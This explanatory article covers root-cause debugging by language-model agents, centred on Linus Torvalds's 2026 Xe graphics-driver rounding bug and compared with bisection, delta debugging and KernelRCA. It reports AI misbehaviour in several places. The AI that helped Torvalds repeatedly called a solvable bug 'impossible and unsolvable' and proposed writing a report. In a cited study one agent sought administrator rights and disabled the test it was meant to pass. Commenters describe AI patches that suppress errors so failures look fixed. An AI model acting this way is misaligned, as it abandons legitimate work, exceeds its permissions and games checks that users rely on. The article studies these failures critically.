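# Language models and root-cause debugging of large software systems

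## Two ways to find a bug: adding checks and understanding the system

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. This may take minutes in a small program, but a single bug in an operating system, a database or a cloud service, with millions of lines of code and many things happening at once, can take an experienced engineer weeks. Programmers now give part of this work to language models, which are AI systems trained on text and code. These models can read source files, run commands and propose changes. Programmers can easily see whether a proposed change stops a crash, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the model found the cause.

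A defect is a mistake in code, configuration or design that makes a failure possible. A failure is wrong behaviour that someone observes, such as a crash, a hang or an incorrect result. The root cause is the defect and the chain of events that together explain the failure and all related observations. The chain matters because the defect and the failure can be far apart, with correct code in between.

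*Scientific Debugging*, a chapter of Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, shows this with a short program that sorts numbers. The command `sample 11 14` should print 11 14 but prints 0 11. The defect is in the line that calls the sorting function. That function takes an array and its length, but the programmer passed a length that also counts the program's name, so the function receives a length of 3 for an array of two numbers. It reads one cell past the end of the array, where the memory happens to hold a 0, and sorts that 0 with the two numbers. The sorted values are 0, 11 and 14, and the output code prints the first two. The sorting function and the output code are both correct, so someone who studies only the line that printed the 0 will find nothing wrong with it.

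The command `sample 11 14` is also a reproducer, a program or procedure that triggers the failure on demand. Without one, nobody can test an idea about the cause until the failure happens to recur.

### Probing and understanding

One way to find the defect is to use probes, which are checks that someone adds or runs to learn about a failure. Examples are a print statement, an assertion (a line that halts the program if a stated condition is false), a trace and a test run. Zeller first uses a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its variables, to confirm that the array starts with 0 just before the output. Zeller then checks the state at the entry to the sorting function, where the array should hold 11 and 14 and the length should be 2. The debugger shows 11, 14, 0 and a length of 3. The state was already bad before the sorting began, which rules out the sorting function. This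 takes little knowledge of sorting. The defect lies between the last place where the state was good and the first place where it was bad, and a check midway between them can halve the code left to search.

The other way starts from what the system is supposed to guarantee. A sorting function should return exactly the values it received, in order. Nobody entered the 0 that appears in the output, and code that only rearranges entries can't add a value, so the function must have received the 0. The most likely reason is that the caller passed the wrong length, so the next step is to check the call. Someone who has made this mistake before may not need to run the program at all. Zeller describes "debugging gurus" who glance at the screen and name the cause, and he attributes this ability to experience with earlier errors.

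Reasoning from the code doesn't require running the program, and it covers every possible run. But its conclusions are only as reliable as the reasoner's understanding of the program, and a surprising failure is a sign that someone's understanding is wrong. A probe gives facts that are hard to dispute, but only about the run it recorded.

In practice people combine adding checks with understanding the system, because neither achieves much alone. Recording everything a large program does would produce more than anyone could read, so somebody has to choose where to add checks, based on a hypothesis. Zeller checked the entry to the sorting function because he suspected that function, and he needed the check to learn that he was wrong. Algorithmic debugging comes closest to adding checks without insight. A tool works backward through a run and prompts the user to judge whether each intermediate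 result is right. On a faulty Python program that turns 2, 1, 3 into 3, 1, 2, four such questions lead to the defective function. But the user has to know what a right answer would look like, and for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, a single question might concern four megabytes of output.

*Plumbline* (2026) combines the two approaches in a routine for finding faults in the training of language models. An agent (a language model run in a loop where it can read files, run commands and act on the results) forms a hypothesis from the failed job's records. It narrows the hypothesis level by level, from the whole run down to a line of code. At each level it picks the test that needs the fewest resources and could reject the hypothesis, such as a run on fewer machines. It then reruns the failed job with one change and no debugging tools to confirm the cause or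 the fix. If no hypothesis is left that a single job could test, a human decides what to do next.

### When to believe a diagnosis

The weakest test of a claimed root cause is whether the failure stops once someone applies the fix. A correct diagnosis should pass this test, but many wrong ones do too. Zeller's lecture slides, *Fixing the Defect*, show a bad repair of the sorting program that leaves the faulty call alone and makes the loop inside the sorting function end one entry earlier. The command now correctly prints 11 14, but the change breaks the function for any caller that passes the correct length. In another slide, a programmer "fixes" a wrong bank balance by adding 45.67 whenever the account number is 123.

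A harder test is whether the explanation accounts for every observation. A length that is one too high explains where the 0 came from, why the 14 vanished (the 0 pushed it off the end of the printout), and why the program fails only when the stray value is smaller than the largest number in the list. The other explanation, that the loop runs one entry too far, also accounts for all of this, but it doesn't explain why the debugger showed a length of 3 before the loop started.

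The strongest test of an explanation is to make a new prediction from it and check it. If the call is at fault, the sorting function should work unchanged once it gets the right length, but if the loop is at fault, the right length will not help. Zeller paused the program at the entry to the function, changed the length from 3 to 2 by hand and resumed it. It printed 11 14, as expected if the call was at fault. This is better evidence than an explanation of facts already known, because people can adjust such an explanation to fit, while a prediction can turn out wrong.

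A symptom patch stops the visible failure but leaves the root cause in place. Sometimes that is a reasonable choice. Zeller accepts workarounds where a real correction is impossible or too risky, provided the programmer marks them as temporary. A patch becomes a problem when everyone mistakes it for a repair. An early edition of the O'Reilly handbook *Linux Device Drivers* explains that Linux had no built-in interactive debugger because its creator, Linus Torvalds, feared that such tools lead people to patch symptoms.

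### How an agent debugs

An agent that gets a bug report reads some of the code, guesses at a cause, adds a check or writes a small script, runs it, reads the output and repeats the process. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, lists typical steps for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. A careful human would follow a similar procedure. But the last step checks only that the failure has stopped, and the list doesn't include explaining why it happened.

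An explanation of a failure helps an agent considerably. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool that runs failing and passing tests, records which conditions held and how values compared, and lists the points where the failing runs diverge from the passing ones, in order of execution. They gave five agents 300 bug reports from real software projects, with and without this list. With the model Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of reports resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers cut the list down to bare locations, so knowing where to look was not enough. The tool needs a test that already reproduces the failure. A report counts as "resolved" when the benchmark's tests pass, which a symptom patch can also achieve.

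An agent can work only from what fits in its context window, including the code it has read, the output of its commands and the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the window of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, as 1 million tokens, or word fragments. A small program fits easily, and agents then hardly need probes. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line defects in Python programs that were typically about a dozen lines long. Three agents identified the right line from the source alone in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases. When the researchers disguised the programs and offered a debugger, the agents used it in at most 6.2% of runs, and two of the three mostly just ran the program on inputs they chose. The researchers warn that these results don't carry over directly to software spread across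 many files.

Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that performance degrades as the context window fills up during longer sessions. Near the limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic says that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. If the result of an early probe is also lost, the agent may return to an idea it has already ruled out. Human debuggers have this problem too. Zeller tells them to keep a logbook, and compares working without one to playing the code-breaking game Mastermind from memory.

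An agent's use of probes also depends on what it is allowed to run. Depending on the settings, Claude Code asks the user before every shell command, or has a second program block risky ones. Permission is of little use without a machine on which the failure occurs. An agent that can read the code but not run it has to rely on deduction, however good its ideas for probes are.

The last limit is when the agent stops. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a session ends by default when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The user can instead set a goal and a maximum number of turns, and a second model sends the agent back to work until it meets the goal or runs out of turns. This helps prevent the agent from settling too early for "good enough", but the agent can still meet a goal such as "the crash no longer occurs" by passing only the weakest test.

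Agents sometimes stop investigating too early and sometimes continue when they are stuck. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examines 100 cases in which a simple agent failed to find the cause of a problem in microservices, applications made of many small programs that call each other over a network. In 57 of them, the model stopped reasoning before it reached the true cause. In another 35, it found the cause but ranked something else higher. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake by sabotaging solvable repair tasks, for example by making the source folder read-only. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to see that it was stuck, yet a third of the runs continued until their budget ran out. One agent tried to gain administrator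 rights and disabled the test it was supposed to make pass. When the researchers added a tool for calling a human and told the agents that not finishing was acceptable, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. At least some of this failure therefore came from the guidance the models had rather than their ability to reason.

### Why kernel bugs are hard

Some of the most difficult bugs are in kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system and shares out memory, processor time and devices among other programs. A driver is code that operates one kind of device, such as a graphics card. When the Linux kernel hits a serious error, it usually prints a report called an Oops, which includes the sequence of function calls that led to the error. It can also save a crash dump, a copy of the system's memory at the moment of the crash. *Bug hunting*, in the Linux kernel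 documentation, explains how to turn an address in an Oops into a line of source code. The failure surfaced at that line, which may be as far from the defect as the printed 0 was from the faulty call. A memory-error detector can reduce that distance by checking memory accesses as the program runs and reporting code that touches memory it should not, such as the cell past the end of an array. A fuzzer feeds a program random or altered inputs until something breaks, and the input that broke it can often serve as a reproducer.

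Timing, hardware and privilege make debugging harder in a kernel than elsewhere. Several processors run kernel code at once, and some failures occur only if two of them reach the same data in a particular order. Adding a print statement can shift the timing enough to hide the problem. Other failures occur only with a particular device, which the person reading the code may not own. Kernel code can generally write to any part of memory, so a defect in one driver can corrupt an unrelated component's data. A kernel error can also crash the whole machine and, as O'Reilly's *Debugging Techniques* (2005) points out, destroy much of the evidence.

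The bug could also be anywhere in a very large amount of code. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* puts the largest component, the driver for AMD graphics chips, at nearly 6.4 million lines. Even if each line took only one token, and most take several, a context window of 1 million tokens would hold less than a fortieth of the kernel.

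## Linus Torvalds and the graphics driver bug that took 18 boots

On 20 August 2026 Linus Torvalds committed a fix to Xe, the Linux driver for recent Intel graphics cards. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* (2026) calls this rare, because Torvalds now mostly reviews and merges other people's changes. He found the defect with the help of an AI. The fix is close to a single line and makes the driver round a number down instead of up. Reaching this fix took 24 patches of debugging code and 18 boots of the kernel.

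After every cold boot (a start from power-off), the machine showed a black screen but otherwise worked. The compositor, which combines all the windows into one picture, failed on its first request to the graphics card. GDM, the program that runs the login screen, then restarted the compositor over and over. Restarting GDM made the problem go away.

### A limit rounded the wrong way

Torvalds's card, a Battlemage G21, has 16 GiB of its own memory. The card compresses some of the data there and keeps records of the compression in a reserved region near the top of the memory, where ordinary data must not be stored. Ghimiray, in *drm/xe/xe2*, gives the ratio for this generation of cards as one byte of records per 512 bytes of memory, or 32 MiB on a 16 GiB card.

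The driver makes the memory below the reserved region available to programs. To find where the region begins, it reads a start address from the hardware and multiplies it by the number of active sections in the card's cache. Until August 2026, it then rounded the result up to the next multiple of 128 KiB and passed everything below the rounded address to the allocator, the code that hands out free memory. Unless the region began exactly on a multiple of 128 KiB, the rounded address lay inside it, and the allocator treated the strip between the true start and the rounded one as free.

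Suppose the region begins 100 KiB past a multiple of 128 KiB. Rounding up moves the limit another 28 KiB, so 28 KiB of reserved memory becomes available for allocation. On Torvalds's card, the region began at the hexadecimal address 0x3fafff800 and the driver rounded this up to 0x3fb000000, which made only 2 KiB of reserved memory available.

| | Illustration | Torvalds's card |
|---|---|---|
| True start, measured from the last multiple of 128 KiB | 100 KiB | 126 KiB |
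| Limit after the old rounding | 128 KiB | 128 KiB |
| Reserved memory on offer as free | 28 KiB | 2 KiB |
| Limit after the fix, which rounds down to a multiple of 4 KiB | 100 KiB | 124 KiB |
| Usable memory lost through the fix | none | 2 KiB |

The fix replaced `round_up(offset, SZ_128K)` with `round_down(offset, SZ_4K)` (Foma, 2026). It rounds to 4 KiB because the allocator works in pages of that size.

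The strip took up only 2 KiB, about one part in 8 million of the card's memory, but on every cold boot the allocator placed a page table on the one page that contained it. A page table is a list the card uses to look up where a program's data is. The second half of this table lay in the reserved region, and the compression hardware wrote its records over it, destroying the entry for the area where the compositor kept its commands. The card couldn't fetch those commands, so the compositor's first request failed. *Torvalds* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that restarting GDM helped because the next set of page tables landed somewhere else.

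The failure surfaced in the compositor, which had not caused it and where very little of this was visible. The compression hardware overwrote the table before ordinary programs had started, without going through a page table itself and without any program sending work to the card. Neither a full trace of software writes to that page nor a memory-error detector would have shown the damage.

Restarting GDM automatically after each boot would have been an easy way to patch the symptom. The screen would have come on, but the allocator would have kept allocating the same 2 KiB, which might next have held part of an image or another program's data.

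The return of the picture after the fix is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because any change that moved the page table would have brought the picture back. Better evidence comes from reading the page after the fix had taken it out of use. An empty page would have counted against the diagnosis, but the page contained compression records, even though no software should have been using it. The commit message lists four of these records, at positions 369 to 375 of the page's 512 slots, all in the half that belonged to the hardware.

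### The check that stopped failing in 2024

The rounding was itself a bug fix. The original code, by the Intel engineer Ghimiray, calculated the start of the reserved region without rounding and then checked it with an assertion. Another reserved region, called GSM, should sit directly above the compression records, which Intel abbreviates as CCS. The start of the records should therefore equal the start of GSM minus the size of the records. If the two numbers differed, the driver reported a "Hole between CCS and GSM".

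In September 2024 another Intel engineer, Auld (2024), in *[PATCH] drm/xe/vram*, reported that this assertion was failing on some Battlemage cards, along with other assertions that failed because a memory size had a strange alignment. Auld thought a misaligned start address was the likely cause of all the failures. According to the patch, software should round the address up to the nearest 128 KiB under the hardware specification, so Auld added a line that did this.

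The second version of the patch rounded the number at the wrong step. Lin (2024), in *[PATCH v2] drm/xe/vram*, tested it and replied that it worked. Twenty-four minutes later, Lin wrote again to explain that the patch, which Lin had applied by hand, had the rounding after the multiplication, while Auld's version had it before. The order changes the result. In an invented example where the hardware reports 10 KiB and there are four cache sections, rounding first gives 512 KiB and rounding last gives 128 KiB. Auld moved the rounding after the multiplication. De Marchi (2024), in *[PATCH v3] drm/xe/vram*, reported that this version "now works" on the Battlemage card at hand, and accepted it. Ghimiray, who had written the original check, also reviewed it.

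Rounding made the assertion pass when it should have failed. The assertion compares the driver's start address with a number that is always a multiple of 128 KiB. On Torvalds's card, the address from the hardware was 2 KiB below that number, and rounding up added exactly the missing 2 KiB. This changed only the driver's number, while the hardware's records stayed in the same place. The assertion was meant to catch a start address that didn't fit, but after the rounding it could no longer fail when the address was misaligned. Most users would never have seen it fail anyway, because the kernel includes this check only when built with a debugging option.

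In his commit, Torvalds names the 2024 patch as the change that introduced the defect, which makes it worse than a patch that only hides a symptom. The people involved weren't careless. They had a specification, tried the change on real cards, and one tester caught a mistake in it. As far as their messages show, "works" meant that the assertions had stopped failing, and nobody mentions checking what the memory just below the new limit contained. When a language model makes a test pass without finding the cause, it makes a mistake that experienced engineers also make.

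The 2024 patch also made the bug harder to find by reading the code. The line carried the comment "SW must round up to nearest 128K", and the patch that added it cited the specification, so a careful reader, human or AI, had some reason to take it as settled. Torvalds replaced both the rounding and the assertion. The new assertion requires only that the compression records do not run into GSM, and a wrong address can make it fail.

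### Who did what

Willison (2026) reproduces a personal note that Torvalds added below the technical part of the commit message. In it, Torvalds calls the work "a debug session from hell, enormously helped by an AI". The AI added debugging code and analysed the results over 24 patches. Torvalds writes that he would like to call it his "tireless helper", but that it stated several times that the problem was "impossible and unsolvable" and that they should just write a report. It carried on when he pushed, and he suspects that its trainers were less stubborn than he is. In the end he gave it credit and let it write the technical part of the message.

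The AI therefore wrote the published explanation of the bug, and Torvalds signed it. There is no sign that AI authorship made the explanation less reliable. The addresses differ by 2 KiB, as it states, and the overwritten slots are where they should be if it is correct.

Adding a check to a driver generally means building a modified kernel and booting it, and this failure appeared only after a cold boot. Torvalds and the AI could therefore gather evidence only once per boot, whereas agents that debug small programs can run a test in seconds and try again. There were more patches than boots, so some boots must have tested several patches together.

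Cornelißen concludes that agents are good for the repetitive work that comes before an insight, but not for the insight itself. The claim about repetitive work fits what Torvalds wrote, but the claim about insight goes further than the evidence. Torvalds doesn't say in the commit message who first suspected the rounding, and it may well have been the AI, since it was analysing the output at every step.

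It's FOSS gives more of the credit to Torvalds, arguing that his experience let him see what the AI was getting right or wrong. In its view, he would have found the bug alone, but later, while a novice would have believed the AI and given up. That could be true, but nobody tested it. Torvalds's note mentions his stubbornness but doesn't mention how much he had to correct the AI's reasoning. An automatic instruction to keep going might have done as well if stubbornness was all he added, but not if he was also choosing which ideas to pursue. The commit doesn't settle which it was, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to run such a session without an expert.

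One session also cannot show how much time the AI saved. Nobody worked on the same bug without the AI or with a different model, and Torvalds does not say how many hours the work took. Eighteen boots might be many or few for this kind of search. The case does show that in 2026 an AI, with an expert pushing it, could write and interpret probes for a kernel bug in which the hardware did the damage, until they found a root cause that explained all the observations.

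Neither the commit nor Torvalds's other remarks on it name the AI model he used, according to Cornelißen. It's FOSS notes that he used Google's Gemini for a hobby project the previous winter, but that is weak evidence of what he used in August.

Torvalds is a fairly credible source because he had no product to sell and reported the AI's worst behaviour along with his praise. But he wasn't neutral. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* (2026) traces his views from October 2024, when he complained that hype dominated the AI industry, to July 2026, when he told kernel developers that AI's usefulness as a tool was no longer seriously in doubt.

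### Giving up too early

The AI was wrong that the problem was unsolvable, and the probes it later wrote helped prove this. They also showed that it could write debugging code and read the output. More evidence was available because the screen went black on every cold boot. The bug could therefore be reproduced reliably, and with such a bug there is nearly always another probe to run. When the AI stopped, it lacked a reason to continue, and Torvalds gave it one.

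Nobody has published the AI's reasons for stopping. It may have ruled out all the software that could have changed the page table. The corruption would then look impossible to anyone who assumed that only software writes there. When the evidence seems to rule out every explanation, one of the underlying assumptions is usually false, and the useful next step is to list and test them. A report written at that point would have recorded the false assumption as a finding.

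Other people blame training. One commenter on Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) suspects that developers train models to stop so that they don't get stuck and use up tokens. Another thinks that training models not to invent solutions has taught them to answer that there is no solution. No one in the thread offers evidence for these guesses. The first-hand reports there are a little more useful. One reader says that Claude, after many rounds on a task, sometimes suggests that more time on it is probably not worthwhile, and that it volunteers to write reports nobody asked for. Another gets past such excuses by clearing the session and splitting the problem into smaller pieces. These commenters were mostly describing work other than kernel debugging, but the behaviour is close to what Torvalds encountered.

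Foma, an AI agent that publishes its own notes, points out that this failure is easy to miss because an offer to write a report sounds as if the work were over, whereas a wrong patch is easy to throw away. Foma says it does the same on long investigations, starting the incident note while it still has a probe to run. This self-description is weak evidence about how agents behave, but the point about reports doesn't depend on it.

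A report can also do damage after someone sends it. One of the Slashdot readers received an AI-assisted bug report with a patch that made the program ignore all errors from a certain check and carry on as if a later step were unnecessary. That step happened to be unnecessary on the sender's machine, so the bug looked fixed.

Agents should still give up sometimes. Permission to stop helped the agents that Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave sabotaged tasks, but it might have ended Torvalds's search after a few boots. An agent could tell the two situations apart by checking whether it can name the obstacle and say who could remove it. An agent facing a read-only folder can do both. Torvalds mentions no such obstacle, only the flat statement that the problem was impossible. If an agent had to either name the obstacle or propose the next probe, it would have had to keep working on the black screen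 but could still have stopped at the folder.

It is hard to tell from cases like this one how often agents abandon bugs they could solve. There is a commit to read here because Torvalds refused to stop, but users who take the AI's advice and give up usually don't leave one.

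## What systematic instrumentation finds without a language model

Some debugging methods repeatedly apply a test that separates good runs from bad ones, following a fixed rule until few candidates for the defect remain. They need no language model and little understanding of the program. Anyone judging a language model as a debugger should compare it with these methods, because they often take few resources to run and their fixed rule keeps them from stopping early.

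### Bisection

Bisection works on regressions, which are failures that appear in a new version of a program that used to work. Developers record each change as a commit, so one of the commits between the last good version and the first bad one should be responsible. The programmer tests the version in the middle. If it fails, the faulty commit is in the older half, and if it works, the faulty commit is in the newer half. The programmer then repeats the test on that half. Because 2^14 is 16,384, searching 15,000 commits takes about 14 tests. A kernel release is roughly that size. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counts 14,344 changes in Linux 6.19, excluding merges.

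The Linux kernel documentation's *How to verify bugs and bisect regressions* says a typical search involves compiling about 15 kernels, each of which takes 10 to 15 minutes on an ordinary PC. That comes to two and a half to four hours of compiling, plus a reboot and a test for each kernel. Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, can run the search unattended if given a script that reports whether a version is good, bad or impossible to test. In Git's documentation, the kernel developer Ingo Molnar says he bisects about once a day.

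The arithmetic holds only if every verdict is right. *Bisecting a regression*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that a single wrong verdict sends the rest of the search off course. If the tester marks a bad version as good, the search moves to newer commits, which all contain the defect, so every remaining test fails. The search then ends at the commit just after the misjudged version, which did not cause the defect. An unbroken run of "bad" verdicts up to the end is therefore a reason to suspect an earlier mistake. The documentation recommends reverting the identified commit on top of the latest code, where possible, to see whether the failure goes away.

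Wrong verdicts are most likely when the failure is intermittent. One failing run is enough to call a version bad, but one clean run proves little. Suppose a bad version fails in one run out of five, independently each time. It survives one run with probability 0.8 and n runs in a row with probability 0.8^n. Calling a version good with 95% confidence means that a bad version would get through at most 5% of the time:

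0.8^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4

A failure that occurs in one run out of five has a 5.5% chance of not appearing in 13 runs and a 4.4% chance of not appearing in 14, so a tester who wants less than a 5% chance of missing it needs 14 runs. For rarer failures, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. A failure that occurs once in a hundred runs requires 299.

Fourteen runs per version are still too few for a whole bisection. If half of the 14 versions tested are bad, the probability of judging all seven bad ones correctly is 0.956^7, or about 73%. Raising that to 95% takes 23 clean runs per version. Since a bad version takes about five runs on average to fail, the search then needs roughly 200 runs, instead of the 14 that would be enough if the bug appeared on every run. Torvalds did not need repeated runs in his 18-boot search because the black screen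 appeared on every cold boot.

### Delta debugging

Bisection looks for one responsible change, but a failing input often contains several parts that cause trouble only together. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, published an algorithm for this case, called delta debugging. It starts from an input that makes the program fail and an automated test, and it removes whatever the failure doesn't need:

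1. Split the input into two parts.
2. Test each part alone. If one of them fails, keep only that part and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and test the rest. If a shortened input fails, keep it and go back to step 2 with the remaining parts.
4. Otherwise, split the parts into smaller ones and go back to step 2. Stop when every part is a single element and none can be left out.

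In an invented example, a calculator crashes whenever its input contains an opening bracket followed by a closing one, and a user types `12(34)56`. The table omits inputs that the algorithm has already tested.

| Inputs tested | Crash? | Input kept |
|---|---|---|
| `12(3` and `4)56` | neither | `12(34)56` |
| `12`, `(3`, `4)` and `56` | none | `12(34)56` |
| `(34)56` | yes | `(34)56` |
| `(356` | no | `(34)56` |
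| `(34)` | yes | `(34)` |
| `(`, `3`, `4` and `)` | none | `(34)` |
| `34)` | no | `(34)` |
| `(4)` | yes | `(4)` |
| `()` | yes | `()` |

In this example, 16 tests reduce the input to the two brackets, and the crash occurs only when both are present. In general, the algorithm guarantees that removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing input may still exist, because the input might still fail with two elements removed at once. For an input of n elements, the algorithm runs between about 2 log₂ n tests, when a single element causes the failure, and n² + 3n tests in the worst case. For eight characters, that is 6 to 88 tests.

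Zeller and Hildebrandt tried this on a bug report for the web browser Mozilla, which crashed when a user printed a certain page. Their tool replayed the recorded mouse and keyboard actions and cut them from 95 to 3: open the print dialog, press the mouse button on "Print" and release it. It then reduced the page from 896 lines of HTML to a single line containing a selection menu. The two searches took 139 tests and 35 minutes on a PC from around 2000. The algorithm used no knowledge of browsers or HTML. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) applies the algorithm to code changes and executed statements as well as to inputs.

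### Spectrum-based localisation

Bisection and delta debugging create new runs, whereas spectrum-based fault localisation mostly uses the runs of a project's existing test suite. Fault localisation means identifying the file, function or line that contains the defect. In the spectrum-based form, a tool records which lines each test executes and ranks the lines by how closely their execution is associated with failure.

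A common way to score a line is the Ochiai formula, a measure of similarity that comes from biology:

score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that execute the line, p is the number of passing tests that execute it, and F is the number of failing tests in total. A line that runs in every failing test and no passing test scores 1, and a line that runs in no failing test scores 0. Suppose a suite has six tests, of which two fail:

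| Line | Failing tests that run it (f) | Passing tests that run it (p) | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 / √(2 × 6) = 0.58 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71 | 2 |

Line B ranks first because it runs in both failures and in only one passing test. Line C never runs in a passing test, but it can't explain the failure that occurred without it. Line A ranks last because it runs in every test.

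That low rank is a problem when the defect is in a line that always runs. In Zeller's sorting program, every run executes the faulty call, whether or not the output is wrong, so the call would get the same score as every other line that always runs. The rounding in the Xe driver also happened on machines that worked. Counting lines helps only if a run is more likely to fail when it reaches the defective code.

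### What makes a probe worth its cost

All of these methods rest on the principle that a good probe splits the remaining possibilities evenly for the effort it takes. Identifying one commit among 15,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 15,000, or about 13.9, bits of information. A test with two outcomes gives at most one bit, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than 14 such tests. A test gives the full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely, and one that comes out the same way nine times in ten gives only 0.47 bits on average.

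The time a test takes matters as much as how evenly it splits the hypotheses. If the even test takes an hour and the lopsided one takes ten minutes, the lopsided test is the better choice because it yields almost three bits an hour, compared with one for the even test. A test can also have more than two outcomes. A memory dump or a trace may rule out many hypotheses at once, so it can be worth waiting for a slow boot to get one.

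The same arithmetic gives the number of tests that knowledge of the system saves. Suppose an engineer is certain that a regression comes from the graphics driver, and only 300 of the 15,000 commits touch it. This rules out 98% of the candidates but saves just five tests, because 300 commits still need nine. That saving matters little when a script runs the tests overnight, but it matters a lot when someone has to power-cycle a machine for each one. If the engineer is wrong about the driver, the shorter search will identify the wrong commit.

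*Why does my program fail* (Zeller, 2002) contrasts software debugging with classical diagnosis, where people rely on models of the system because measuring and experimenting are expensive. Software is different when people can examine every part of it and repeat experiments automatically. Kernels are somewhere in between, and how easily people can do this depends largely on whether the failure also occurs in a virtual machine.

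### KernelRCA

*KernelRCA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents a tool that diagnoses memory corruption in the kernel, in which code reads or writes memory it should not touch. The tool works back from the point where the kernel crashed. It needs the kernel's source code and a C program that reproduces the crash, typically one that a fuzzer found.

The tool runs the reproducer on a kernel inside an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor. It records the contents of the commonly used registers, the processor's small internal stores, for every traced instruction, and the address, size and value of every memory access. Recording the whole kernel would take too long, so the tool traces only the reproducer's own process and the tasks it triggers, such as work the kernel postpones. It pauses recording whenever the kernel switches to anything else.

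It then discards instructions that are unlikely to matter, such as those in the most urgent interrupt handlers, which Gu and colleagues found were involved in only 4 of the 100 bugs they checked. It also shrinks each call that allocates or frees memory to one entry. On average, this reduces the trace from 20.9 million instructions to 1.0 million.

The tool next goes through the trace in order and records which instruction last wrote each register and each memory cell. Whenever an instruction reads a value, the tool can link that instruction to the one that wrote the value, even if the write happened in a different task. These links form a graph of where all the data came from.

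Most of this graph is harmless, so the tool marks instructions that break a rule about memory:

- They use an invalid address or go past the end of an allocated block.
- They read memory before anything has initialised it, or access it after the kernel has freed it.
- They read data as a different type from the one under which other code stored it.

It then picks the path through the graph that ends at the crash and has the most marked instructions. The idea is that a defect tends to cause a series of irregularities, so the path with the most of them should reach furthest back.

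One of the bugs was in io_uring, a part of the kernel that handles input and output. One system call (a program's request to the kernel) stored a pointer to a record describing an identity. A later system call fetched the pointer but treated the record as a different, longer type that holds credentials. It read a field past the end of the actual record and crashed when it used the contents as an address. The crash report shows only this last step. KernelRCA's chain goes back through the invalid address and the read past the end to the misread type. KernelRCA would not have chosen a path that began at the read past the end, because that path would have contained fewer irregularities. The actual fix changed the line that misread the type.

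Gu and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 306 bugs that met their criteria on syzbot, a public service that fuzzes the kernel and publishes what it finds. They reproduced 65 of them in three weeks. Two experts compared each chain with the developers' fix and judged 54 of the 65 correct. On average, a diagnosis took 97 seconds, and the final report contained 9.5 of the roughly 6,100 instructions that had passed data to the crashing one, directly or indirectly.

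In 26 of the 54 cases, the chain included an instruction that the fix changed. The ordinary crash reports, including those from the kernel's memory-error detector, included one in 14 cases. Syzbot also bisects automatically, but it did much worse than the arithmetic of bisection suggests. It never finished for 18 of the 54 bugs, and it named an unrelated commit for another 12. The comparison somewhat favours KernelRCA because it leaves out the 11 bugs that KernelRCA got wrong. Bisection also did better on seven bugs, which Gu and colleagues attribute to faulty logic rather than faulty memory handling. In two of these, the chain was 15,000 and 26,000 instructions away from the fix, while the commit that syzbot named had changed the same code as the fix.

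Five of the 11 wrong diagnoses involved data from outside the traced tasks, such as a memory block that existed before the reproducer started. The tool skipped this data to save time. Three others involved address calculations that the tool couldn't break down. The remaining three each had a different cause, one of which was running out of memory.

#### Do the chains help people?

Gu and colleagues ran a user study to test whether the chains help people understand a bug. They invited 27 people who work on the Linux kernel, and 19 answered. Fifteen of them had three years of kernel experience or less, and nobody had more than six. Each questionnaire covered three bugs from a pool of 18. Participants read the crash report, rated how well they understood the root cause on a five-level scale, then read the chain and rated their understanding again. The average rating rose from 2.28 to 3.70. Participants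 rated the tool's helpfulness at 4.05 out of 5.

Participants rated how well they felt they understood the bug, but did not have to state its cause or write a fix. Everyone saw the chain second, so part of the gain may come from spending more time on the bug. A control group given the crash report and a few more minutes with the source code would have shown how large that part is. When asked about fixing the bug, 16 participants said the chain pointed them to important places in the code, but only one felt able to fix it after reading the chain. The study is decent evidence that the chains are a better starting point than crash reports, but weak evidence that they make anyone faster or more accurate.

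### Telling a good run from a bad one

All of this depends on the test. If the test accepts any crash, delta debugging can shrink an input until it triggers a different bug. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the delta debugging paper, describes feeding 10,000 random characters to the typesetting program TROFF, which crashed. With a test that accepted any crash, the input shrank to 3 characters. When the test also required the same sequence of function calls at the moment of the crash, 393 characters remained. Most of the difference came from switching to a failure that was easier to trigger. A stricter test isn't always better, because if it compares the entire memory, nearly every character will seem to matter.

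KernelRCA doesn't need good runs for comparison, but only because its memory rules define what counts as bad. If a kernel returned a wrong number without breaking any of these rules, KernelRCA would have nothing to mark. The failure must also be reproducible. Gu and colleagues examined three of the 35 bugs they had failed to reproduce and found three different reasons: too few parallel threads, a reproducer that relied on unstable timing, and interference from a second bug.

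### Probes that make the failure vanish

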